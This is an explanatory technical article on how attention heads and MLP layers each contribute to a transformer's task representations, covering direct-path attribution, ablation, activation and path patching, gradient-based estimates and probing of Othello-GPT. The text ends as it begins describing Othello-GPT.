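# Attention heads and MLP layers: how much each contributes to a model's representation of a task, and what unexplained MLP computation may hide

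## Attention heads, MLPs and the vectors they add together

A transformer, the neural-network design behind current large language models, computes with two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), also called feed-forward layers, transform the information at each position separately. Each head and MLP produces a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model adds to a running total. By the end of the computation, that total has to contain whatever the task needs, such as the position on a game board or which of two answers is better.

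Because the total is a sum, we can ask how much of a model's representation of a task comes from the attention heads and how much comes from the MLPs. Researchers understand many attention heads fairly well but most MLPs rather poorly, so it also matters what an explanation misses when it treats the MLPs as black boxes.

MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters (adjustable numbers) in each layer of a standard transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, counted about 4*d*² parameters per layer for attention and 8*d*² for the MLP, where *d* is the length of the running vector. Many of the largest recent models replace the single MLP with a "mixture of experts", a large set of MLPs of which only a few run for any given token. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active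 at a time. Nearly all the inactive parameters belong to experts, so MLPs must hold well over nine-tenths of the model's parameters.

### One token through one layer

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". The model first splits the text into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding. At the last arrow, this vector encodes little more than the fact that the token is an arrow. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention head and MLP adds its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 numbers at each position.

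The attention heads of the layer go first. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper that introduced the term "residual stream" for transformers, describe a head's work in three steps. The head multiplies the stream at each visible position *j* by a matrix $W_V$, which extracts a short "value" vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It then averages those value vectors with weights $A_{ij}$, the attention pattern, which are positive and sum to one. Finally it multiplies the average by a second matrix, $W_O$, to get a vector as long as the stream. The output at position *i* is therefore

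$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

If a head at the last arrow puts nearly all its attention weight on "Corn", it adds a transformed copy of part of the stream at "Corn" to the stream at the arrow. The head computes its attention weights by comparing the streams at the two positions, using different matrices from those that transform the copy. Where a head copies from is therefore separate from what it copies, and once the attention weights are fixed, the copying is linear.

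A layer runs its heads in parallel. In standard descriptions of the architecture, the layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one large matrix, which hides the individual heads. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as letting each head add its own vector, so a single head's contribution can be described separately.

The MLP then reads the updated stream at the last arrow, and only there. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron has an input vector $k_n$ that it reads and an output vector $v_n$ that it writes. Geva and colleagues express the output as a weighted sum over neurons plus a constant:

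$$m(x) = \sum_n f(k_n \cdot x)\, v_n + b .$$

The dot product $k_n \cdot x$ measures how far the stream points along the neuron's input direction, and *f* is the nonlinearity. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With ReLU, a dot product of 2 makes the neuron add $2v_n$, and a dot product of −3 makes it add nothing. Different inputs therefore activate different sets of neurons. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. Graduate students examined the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons and found some recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. These fragments are extreme cases, so they reveal little about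 what a neuron does when it is only mildly active.

Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads two input directions and multiplies the results. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that such a neuron can either add or subtract its output vector.

Without *f*, an MLP layer would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. How much a trained model relies on this nonlinearity varies greatly from layer to layer. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear approximation and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. In GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, perplexity rose by 1.6% at the least affected middle layer and by 12.3% at the last layer. In Pythia-2.8B,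 linearising the first layer raised it by 513%. These figures are averages over ordinary text, so a small rise can hide large effects at particular positions. Balogh found that removing the nonlinearity matters little at most positions but a great deal at a few.

### The final vector as a sum

Write $x_{l-1}$ for the stream entering layer *l*, $a_{l,h}$ for the output of head *h* in that layer and $m_l$ for the output of its MLP. The layer performs two additions:

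$$x'_l = x_{l-1} + \sum_h a_{l,h}, \qquad x_l = x'_l + m_l .$$

Substituting each layer's result into the next, through all *L* layers, gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_h a_{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l .$$

The final stream is the embedding plus everything that any head or MLP wrote at that position. This also holds for models such as the Pythia family, which run a layer's heads and MLP in parallel instead of in sequence. The stream does no processing, so a vector stays in the total until a later component writes its opposite. Such cancellation is common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families.

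To produce a prediction, the model multiplies $x_L$ by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of $x_L$ with the vector for "Yellow" is the logit of "Yellow", a raw score, and softmax converts all the scores into probabilities. Because $x_L$ is a sum, its dot product with a token's vector equals the sum of the dot products of its terms, so each head and each MLP adds a definite amount to the logit. Direct-path attribution relies on this.

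Normalisation complicates the addition slightly, because the model rescales the stream before each component reads it, and again before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. For a given input, one can hold this factor fixed, and the components' contributions still add up. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of the normalisation step into the neighbouring matrices.

A deeper difficulty is that later terms depend on earlier ones, since each $m_l$ is a function of everything written before it. For example, an MLP in layer 20 might write a vector favouring "Yellow" only because a head in layer 12 copied information from "Corn". In the sum, the entire vector counts as the MLP's contribution and none of it as the head's. The sum is exact, but it doesn't show which components depended on which.

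Some models released in 2026 also change the addition itself. DeepSeek-V4 carries several streams side by side and updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $F_l$ is an attention or MLP layer, $A_l$ blends the streams into one input for it, $C_l$ spreads its output back over them and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured what the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash does with its four streams. A typical layer effectively used about two. Switching off the mixing in the later half of the model raised perplexity by only 1.9%, against 41% in the earlier half, so in the later half each stream comes close to an ordinary running total.

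Kimi, another Chinese developer, builds its K3 model on a different scheme, Attention Residuals. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares both schemes with ordinary addition and explains that, under Attention Residuals, a layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and earlier outputs, with weights that depend on their content. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the benefit as letting the model learn which earlier outputs to read from. Once the weights are known, the outputs of heads and MLPs still combine linearly, but each layer receives its own weighted average instead of reading from a single running total. Much of the interpretability research has studied GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma, which all use the plain sum.

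### Three meanings of "task representation"

Researchers use the phrase for three different things, and the split between heads and MLPs need not come out the same for each.

The narrowest definition of a task representation is a preference between two answers. Given a prompt that asks for the capital of France, a researcher can subtract the logit of "Rome" from that of "Paris". This logit difference equals the dot product of the normalised final residual stream with a single vector, the unembedding vector for "Paris" minus the one for "Rome". That vector is the readout direction, and the representation is the stream's component along it. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally. However, the measure captures only the choice between two answers that the researcher picked in advance.

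A decodable state is a broader category because it need not correspond to a logit. For example, a model that plays a board game may represent which squares are occupied, though no logit stands for "this square is occupied". To find such a state, researchers collect streams from many positions where they know the true board and fit a linear probe, which consists of a vector *w* and a constant *c* such that $w \cdot x + c$ predicts the state of the square. If the probe is accurate on new positions, a weighted sum can extract the information from the stream, and *w* is the readout direction. This accuracy doesn't show whether later layers use the information. As a stronger test, researchers shift the stream along *w* and check whether the model's moves change to fit the altered board.

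The remaining sense of "task representation" is a vector that makes the model perform a task when inserted. Hendel and colleagues showed the model several demonstrations of a rule, followed by an irrelevant query ("Plum →"), and saved the residual stream at the last arrow at an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a new query with no demonstrations and replaced the stream at the arrow with the saved vector. Across 18 tasks and models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that demonstrations give, while the query without the vector reached 10–20%. They also tested prompts whose demonstrations conflicted with the inserted vector. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the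 time. All the tasks were simple and had single-token answers, so the result may not extend to more complex tasks or longer answers.

Later work refined the method. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the usual approach of averaging the residual stream at the arrow tokens over many prompts for one task. This keeps what the prompts share, such as "find the antonym", and averages out their particular words. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed when inserting it makes the model perform nearly as well as it does with demonstrations and better than it does with the query alone. Other groups found similar vectors, including "function vectors", around the time task vectors were introduced. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), how a model builds and uses these vectors was still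 poorly understood.

A logit difference or a probe comes with a readout direction, so projecting each component's output onto that direction measures its contribution. A task vector has no such direction and takes effect through the layers after it. Heads could in principle write most of the vector while MLPs do most of the computation that turns it into "Yellow".

### Circuits, ablation and superposition

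A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed to explain a behaviour. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, illustrate it with a mechanism from Elhage and colleagues that continues repeated text. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", one head records at "urs" that the preceding token was "D", and a second head uses that record to find "urs" and raise its logit as the next token. In a toy model with no MLPs, these two heads are enough. In full models, a circuit may consist of heads and whole MLPs, or of single neurons, as in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compares how models handle images and text.

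Researchers test such proposals by ablation, replacing a component's output and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. This is crude because later layers may never have received a residual stream with that piece missing, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps the constant part and removes what was specific to the current input. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, such as a prompt with a different correct answer. A component that writes nearly the same vector every time will look important under zero ablation but unimportant under the other methods. The faithfulness of a circuit is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, often expressed as the share of the logit difference that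 remains.

Superposition means storing more features than the stream has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) puts the typical overlap between two random directions at about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is under 2% for a stream of 4,096 numbers. Because of this overlap, features that share space interfere slightly with one another. The pressure to share is strong because, by Elhage and colleagues' count, the neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. They suspected that superposition is why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. An attention pattern can at least be drawn as a picture of which tokens feed which, but there is no comparable picture for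 MLPs. In a later note on Elhage and colleagues' paper, Chris Olah, one of its authors, called the lack of progress on MLPs its biggest weakness.

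## How direct-path attribution divides credit

The residual stream is a sum of vectors, including each component's output. Direct-path attribution projects each component's output onto a readout direction and credits the component with the resulting number. When the readout is a logit, researchers call the method direct logit attribution. Direct-path attribution needs only one run of the model, because that run produces every component's output.

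### From a sum of vectors to a sum of numbers

The model normalises the final stream before the unembedding. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides $x_L$ by its root-mean-square size $\sigma$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain from a vector $\gamma$. For a token *t* with unembedding vector $u_t$, the logit is

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x_L}{\sigma(x_L)}\right) = r_t \cdot x_L, \qquad r_t = \frac{\gamma \odot u_t}{\sigma(x_L)},$$

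where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector $r_t$ would be a fixed readout direction if it did not depend on the stream through $\sigma$. Researchers therefore record $\sigma$ during the run and treat it as a constant, which, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains, makes the components' contributions additive. Substituting the sum for $x_L$ gives

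$$z_t = r_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_{l,h} r_t \cdot a_{l,h} + \sum_l r_t \cdot m_l .$$

These terms add up to exactly the model's logit. But each term only approximates how much the logit would fall without that component, because removing a component also changes $\sigma$. Suppose the stream's projection onto $\gamma \odot u_t$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 10, so the logit is 0.3. Direct-path attribution gives zero credit to a component perpendicular to that direction. Removing the component leaves the 3 unchanged, but if $\sigma$ drops to 8, the logit rises to 0.375.

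Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised again and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token, which is the head's exact direct effect. The frozen-scale estimate differed from the exact effect by 49% of that effect's average size. They then fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$, which raised prediction loss by less than 0.1, and the estimate then matched the exact effect.

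Much of that 49% may come from using a raw logit as the readout. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, put GPT-2's raw logit for the target token at around −100. A 1% change in $\sigma$ moves that logit by about 1, which could be far larger than a single head's contribution, but moves a logit difference of 3 by only 0.03. Adding the same number to every logit also changes the raw logit without changing the model's probabilities, so Chen and colleagues subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from $u_t$. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, describes an equivalent correction, subtracting the mean logit over either the whole vocabulary or the possible answers. A logit difference doesn't need this correction because the added number cancels out.

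### Neurons, source positions and probes

An MLP's output is itself a sum over neurons plus a constant, so its credit splits further:

$$r \cdot m(x) = \sum_n f(k_n \cdot x)\,(r \cdot v_n) + r \cdot b .$$

A neuron with an activation of 2, whose output vector has a projection of 0.3, contributes 0.6. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked this kind of neuron score on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. For the three most important neurons in one late MLP, the direct effects measured by intervention had essentially the same pattern as the projections and differed only in magnitude.

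A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so one can also ask which position supplied the credit. In the notation used earlier, position *j* contributes

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; r \cdot (W_O W_V x_j).$$

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses direct-path attribution to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text without copying it word for word. In the paper's illustration, the answer is the name "Yuki" and the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes a vector perpendicular to the direction for "Yuki", so its score is about zero. Another puts only 8% of its attention there but scores 1.3, so attention weights alone would pick the wrong head.

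Gema and colleagues scored each head by adding up $\phi_j$ over the relevant passage and subtracting the contribution of an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. They then disabled the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their query vectors, which help determine where the heads attend, with averages. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.401 to zero. It fell only to 0.292 when they disabled the 50 heads chosen by the best method based on attention weights. Disabling heads with equally large contributions that came mostly from irrelevant parts of the text made little difference, so deleting vectors that point towards the answer doesn't by itself explain the result.

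The same algebra works for a linear probe. If researchers train a probe $w \cdot x + c$ on the stream after layer *l*, before any normalisation, then

$$w \cdot x_l + c = w \cdot x_0 + \sum_{k \le l}\sum_h w \cdot a_{k,h} + \sum_{k \le l} w \cdot m_k + c .$$

There is no $\sigma$ to freeze, and components after layer *l* are excluded. The constant *c* belongs to no component, but it matters because an MLP may add the same amount to the probe's output on every input while *c* subtracts it again. Whether that MLP deserves any credit depends on what one compares it with.

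### What a percentage depends on

Suppose the embedding contributes +0.2 to a logit difference, two heads contribute +3.0 and −1.0, and an MLP contributes +0.8. The total is 3.0. The heads' net contribution is 2.0, so attention's share is 2.0/3.0, or 67%. If we add up absolute values instead, the heads contribute 4.0 out of 5.0, and attention's share is 80%. Nothing about the model has changed. Other reasonable conventions give further answers:

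| Convention | Attention | MLP | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Absolute sum, each head separate | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Absolute sum, both heads as one unit | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Absolute sum, MLP split into neurons worth +2.8 and −2.0 | 44% | 53% | 2% |
| Net sum, relative to an average prompt | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row assumes that the embedding and the MLP write the same amount on every comparable prompt, while the heads' contributions average to zero. The fourth row shows that a component's absolute share grows when it is split more finely, because positive and negative contributions inside it no longer cancel. An analysis that counts each head separately but each MLP as a whole therefore favours attention. Net shares avoid this problem, but they can exceed 100% or fall below zero. With heads at +4.0 and an MLP at −1.0, attention's net share would be 133%.

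A percentage thus means little without a stated readout, sign convention, units and baseline. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports contributions under two conventions for transformers trained to tell apart elliptic curves of rank 0 and rank 1. Across 50 models, the dominant MLP's mean absolute contribution was 7.5 times that of an individual head, and the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits. The two figures measure different things. The absolute contributions of eight average heads would add up to more than the MLP's, but those heads would explain none of the variance if each wrote a constant.

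Contributions in language models cancel so heavily that the number of components a prediction appears to rest on depends on how they are counted. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, treated every neuron and every channel of every head as a component and scored each by direct projection. Across 18 models, the contributions that pushed against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution. A single prediction rested on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when they were counted by absolute value, but only dozens when they were counted against the net total.

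A small net count doesn't by itself prove that the other components are irrelevant. In the worked example, the +3.0 head alone reaches 100% of the net total, so the count is one, although the other head and the MLP also affect the answer. Oskin has stronger evidence from an intervention on a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The model still produced the same token when only eight selected components were kept at the predicting position and every other neuron and attention channel there was zeroed. Keeping eight random components instead never preserved the token in 115 predictions. But earlier positions ran in full, so the remaining components could still use what heads and MLPs had computed there.

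The choice of baseline can matter more for attention than for the MLP. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, computed attention and MLP contributions separately within each layer of BERT, an older text-encoding model, and tested whether the two combined into the whole layer's contribution. How well they matched depended largely on the baseline chosen for attention and little on the one chosen for the MLP. The study measured how tokens influence one another within a layer, so the pattern may not carry over to logits.

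### Direct and indirect effects

A second example shows a problem that no convention for shares can fix. A head writes a vector of length 2 along a direction perpendicular to the readout. A neuron in a later MLP reads that direction, subtracts a threshold of 1 and computes ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. Its output vector adds 3 logits per unit of activation, and nothing else contributes.

Direct-path attribution credits the head with 0 logits and the MLP with 3. But if we zero the head, the neuron computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, which removes all 3 logits. Zeroing the MLP also removes all 3. The two ablation effects add up to 6, twice the actual total, so they can't be read as percentages that sum to 100. Both components are necessary, and there is no unique answer to what fraction of the credit belongs to the head.

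Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, expresses the distinction in one line. Leaving normalisation aside, a head's output *a* enters the logits as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and $R(a)$ is everything that later layers write. The first term is the direct effect. The second contains the indirect effect, but also whatever the later layers would have written without the head. To isolate what the head caused, we compare $R(a)$ with $R(a')$ for some replacement output $a'$:

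$$\underbrace{W_U\,[a - a' + R(a) - R(a')]}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{W_U\,(a-a')}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{W_U\,[R(a)-R(a')]}_{\text{indirect effect}} .$$

In the example, $a'$ is zero, the head's direct effect is 0, and its indirect effect is 3. The MLP is the last component, so its effect is entirely direct.

The gap between direct and total effects is large in real models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* measured the total effects of 45 heads and MLPs in Chinchilla that had high direct effects. The total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat", and the two components with the highest direct effects had much lower total effects. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) also reports the opposite mismatch, where ablating late heads with no direct credit still shifts the model's preference between two answers. Erasure also makes direct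 credit misleading, since a component can receive credit for a vector that a later component cancels.

Projecting a component's output directly onto the vocabulary can also give a false account of what the component does if it works indirectly. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes an MLP whose output matters only because a later head copies it. Multiplying that output by the unembedding lists tokens that the MLP promotes as a side effect. The correct calculation applies the later head's value and output matrices before the unembedding. If the later head instead uses the MLP's output to determine where it attends, no projection onto the vocabulary describes the MLP's role.

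### Patching components and paths

Activation patching is resample ablation with two prompts that differ in only one respect, and it measures a component's total effect. A common test is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and should continue with "Alice". The altered prompt swaps the two names. Researchers save one component's output on the altered prompt, insert it into a run on the original prompt, let all later layers recompute, and record the change in the logit difference between the names.

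The altered prompt is the baseline. Swapping the names keeps the grammar the same, so a component that only detects that a name must come next shows no effect. Every component needs its own run, so the computation grows with the number of components. Components also interact, and a complete causal account would have to test every subset of them. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, put this at $2^n$ runs for *n* components.

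Path patching separates the routes by which a component acts. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total. Writing out the computation, and giving every occurrence of the input its own label, yields

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

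Each labelled input corresponds to one path through the network. To test a path, researchers use the altered prompt for that input and the original prompt for the others. If $f_0$ is the head in the second example and $f_1$ is the MLP, then changing $x_1$ tests the head's direct path and has no effect. Changing $x_3$ tests the path from the head through the MLP and removes all 3 logits if the head writes nothing on the altered prompt.

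Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this method to the pair of heads that continues repeated text in a two-layer model without MLPs. They first tested the standard account, in which the second head uses the output of a head that records the preceding token to determine where to attend, and takes all its other information directly from the embedding. Those paths explained 28% of the second-layer heads' effect on prediction loss. Adding paths in which a first-layer head passes on information about the token at its own position raised this to 49%, which still left about half of the effect unexplained.

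The earlier version of path patching, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), treats MLPs differently, which affects any comparison between heads and MLPs. To measure a head's effect on the logits, it replaces that head's output, holds all other heads at their original outputs and lets the MLPs recompute. The result therefore includes the head's effects through MLPs, although the paper calls it a direct effect. In the second example, this procedure credits the head with 3 logits, while direct-path attribution gives it none.

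### Gradients through frozen nonlinearities

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by using a gradient, the rate at which the readout changes with a component's output. If the component writes *a* on the original prompt and $a'$ on the altered one, the estimated effect on a readout *L* is

$$\hat{c} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Two forward runs give *a* and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The estimate assumes that the readout changes at a constant rate from *a* to $a'$. In the second example, the head's output drops from 2 to 0, and the rate at 2 is 3 logits per unit, so the estimated change is −6 logits. The true change is −3 because the neuron switches off halfway. The estimate is worse when it starts from the altered prompt, because the neuron is off and the gradient is zero, so restoring the head appears to have no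 effect.

Integrated gradients, another standard method, averages the gradient along a straight line between the two values. The neuron is on for half of that line, so the average rate is 1.5 and the estimate is exactly −3. The method requires computing a separate gradient at each sampled point.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the cost of attribution patching but change the backward pass. They replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$, computed by treating parts of the network as constants:

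- **Normalisation.** The method holds the scale $\sigma$ at its recorded value, as direct-path attribution does.
- **Activation functions.** GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input *z* by a factor $\Phi(z)$ between 0 and 1. The method holds that factor fixed, which turns the neuron into a simple multiplier.
- **Gated MLPs.** An ordinary gradient would credit the product of two inputs once through each input and so count it twice. The method halves the credit.

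The change to GELU makes the largest difference where the curve is flat. Near $z = -0.75$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no credit to the neuron's inputs, even though its output is slightly negative. The frozen factor there is about 0.23, so the inputs still receive credit. With ReLU the frozen factor equals the slope, so RelP would also return −6 in the second example.

The test compared both methods with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives correlations with the exact results for some of the models.

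| Model | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP | MLPs, gradient | MLPs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

In GPT-2 Small, ordinary gradients estimate the effects of attention almost perfectly but those of MLPs very poorly, so a comparison between heads and MLPs based on gradients would be unreliable on the MLP side. RelP largely removes this imbalance, although its correlations are much lower in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size. If a method doubled every effect, as the head's effect was doubled in the second example, its correlation would still be perfect.

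Researchers had thought that normalisation was part of the reason ordinary gradients failed. But attribution patching did not improve significantly when Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2, so RelP's advantage on MLPs may come more from how it handles activation functions.

Newer methods still disagree mostly about MLPs, as Arora and colleagues found when they compared how several methods ranked the heads and MLPs of four models. Their own method learns a score for each component. At each training step, it picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scoring components, replaces the rest with their outputs on an altered prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. It leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of circuit-finding methods, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark score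 averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may produce a larger logit difference than the full model, for instance by leaving out components that reduce that difference.

### Three sources of error in direct-path scores

Gema and colleagues give three reasons why a head's direct-path score can differ from its true contribution. They consider the final normalisation the least serious. It rescales all heads by nearly the same factor at a given step, so it distorts the size of the scores but not their order. However, this means the sizes can't be compared between steps.

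Later attention heads cause a more serious error. They read what an earlier head wrote and can amplify or cancel it, and cancellation can even reverse the sign of the earlier head's true contribution. The third source of error is later MLPs, which can turn a vector unrelated to the answer into one that favours it, as the neuron does in the second example. The errors from later heads and MLPs are worse for heads earlier in the model, because more layers follow them.

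A learned correction can partly repair the first two errors. The tuned lens trains a linear map, with matrix $B_l$, for each layer $l$, so that applying the map and then the unembedding to the residual stream at that layer predicts the model's final output. A head's score then becomes the projection of its output onto $B_l^\top u_t$ instead of $u_t$. With this correction, the highest-scoring heads in Gemma-3-27B were still in the later layers, except for two new ones in layer 11. But the correction wasn't a clear improvement, since disabling its few top-ranked heads did less damage than disabling those chosen by the uncorrected score.

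A linear method can sometimes account for the MLP error, though Gema and colleagues regard it as beyond any such method. If the head in the second example only ever wrote 0 or 2, a linear map of 1.5 logits per unit would recover its effect exactly. A linear map fails when the head also writes values in between, or when the neuron's response depends on what other components write.

Activation patching handles all of these cases, and it picks out different heads. The top ten heads under direct-path scoring and the top ten under patching shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, even though both methods favoured the later layers. In Gemma-3-12B, direct-path scoring also ranked several first-layer heads highly, while patching did not. Later layers may cancel what those heads write, or other heads may do the same job in parallel, so that changing one head at a time shows no effect.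 The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The earlier result from disabling 50 heads together therefore validates the set but gives little evidence about any single head in it.

### Tracing credit backwards

Another remedy, from Chen and colleagues, still uses a single run but traces credit back to the earlier components that influenced each component's output. The method starts with ordinary direct-path scores. It divides an MLP's credit among its neurons according to what each one contributed, then passes each neuron's share to earlier components in proportion to their contributions to the neuron's input $k_n \cdot x$. It divides a head's credit among source positions, then passes it to the components that determined where the head attended and what it copied. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

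In the second example, the method first credits the MLP with 3 logits, all of which go to its one active neuron. The head supplied the neuron's entire input apart from the constant threshold, which the method ignores, so the method passes the 3 logits on to the head. The trace shows a route from the head through the neuron to the logit, which describes what happened better than either 0 or 3 alone.

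Cancellation makes this procedure unstable. If two components push a neuron by +10 and −9, its net input is 1, and dividing by the net gives them shares of +1,000% and −900%. These factors multiply over several layers. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the denominator at or above 80% of the absolute sum. In this example the absolute sum is 19, so the denominator becomes 15.2 and the shares shrink to about 66% and −59%. Without a limit, the method's rankings of input tokens performed no better than chance. Limits from 20% to 200% all worked about equally well. The drawback is that a step with heavy cancellation no longer passes on all the credit it received.

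The scores for how strongly one component drives later ones tracked the effects of ablation well. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers cut components off from all later MLPs and measured how much perplexity rose. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between the scores and the rise in perplexity was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the model. For connections to later attention heads, it was between 0.72 and 0.86.

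The method disagreed with causal results at the first layer. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, it gave first-layer heads so much credit that heads known to perform the task fell in the ranking. Chen and colleagues then ran matched control prompts with three different names, so the model had no repetition to detect. They traced credit back from the heads that suppress the repeated name. One head known to detect duplicates appeared in 96.5% of the traces on IOI prompts and 55.5% on the controls, and its share of the credit fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. A typical first-layer head appeared in every trace on both kinds of prompt, and its share rose from 10.8% to 14.7% on the controls.

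The researchers suggest that first-layer components act like a bias, contributing heavily on every prompt whether or not the task is present. Later components did receive those vectors, so the credit is real, but it isn't specific to the task. Only the comparison with the control prompts revealed this.

Such a comparison isn't always possible. For the task with years, Chen and colleagues had no matched prompt without the same computation, so they removed first-layer components from the ranking. In all four connections they checked, a component identified by earlier causal work then ranked in the top four, whereas in the full ranking the best-placed such component was typically near tenth. But removing a whole layer also discards any task-specific computation it does. In GPT-2 Small, that layer includes the first MLP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe as an "extended embedding" and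 for which linear approximations are especially unreliable.

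## Attention and MLPs in models that track a game board

Board games are well suited to measuring how much attention heads and MLPs each contribute to a model's representation, because the list of moves determines the board exactly. Researchers can train and check a linear probe for every square, then use it as the readout for direct-path attribution. Such an exact record of what the residual stream should contain is rarely available for language models.

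### Othello-GPT and its hidden board

Most of this research uses Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on 20 million games of Othello with randomly chosen legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Each token is one move, such as "D3". The model is trained only to predict the next move, and its input never includes the board or the rules. It has eight layers, usually numbered 0 to 7, each with eight attention heads and an MLP with 2,048 neurons.

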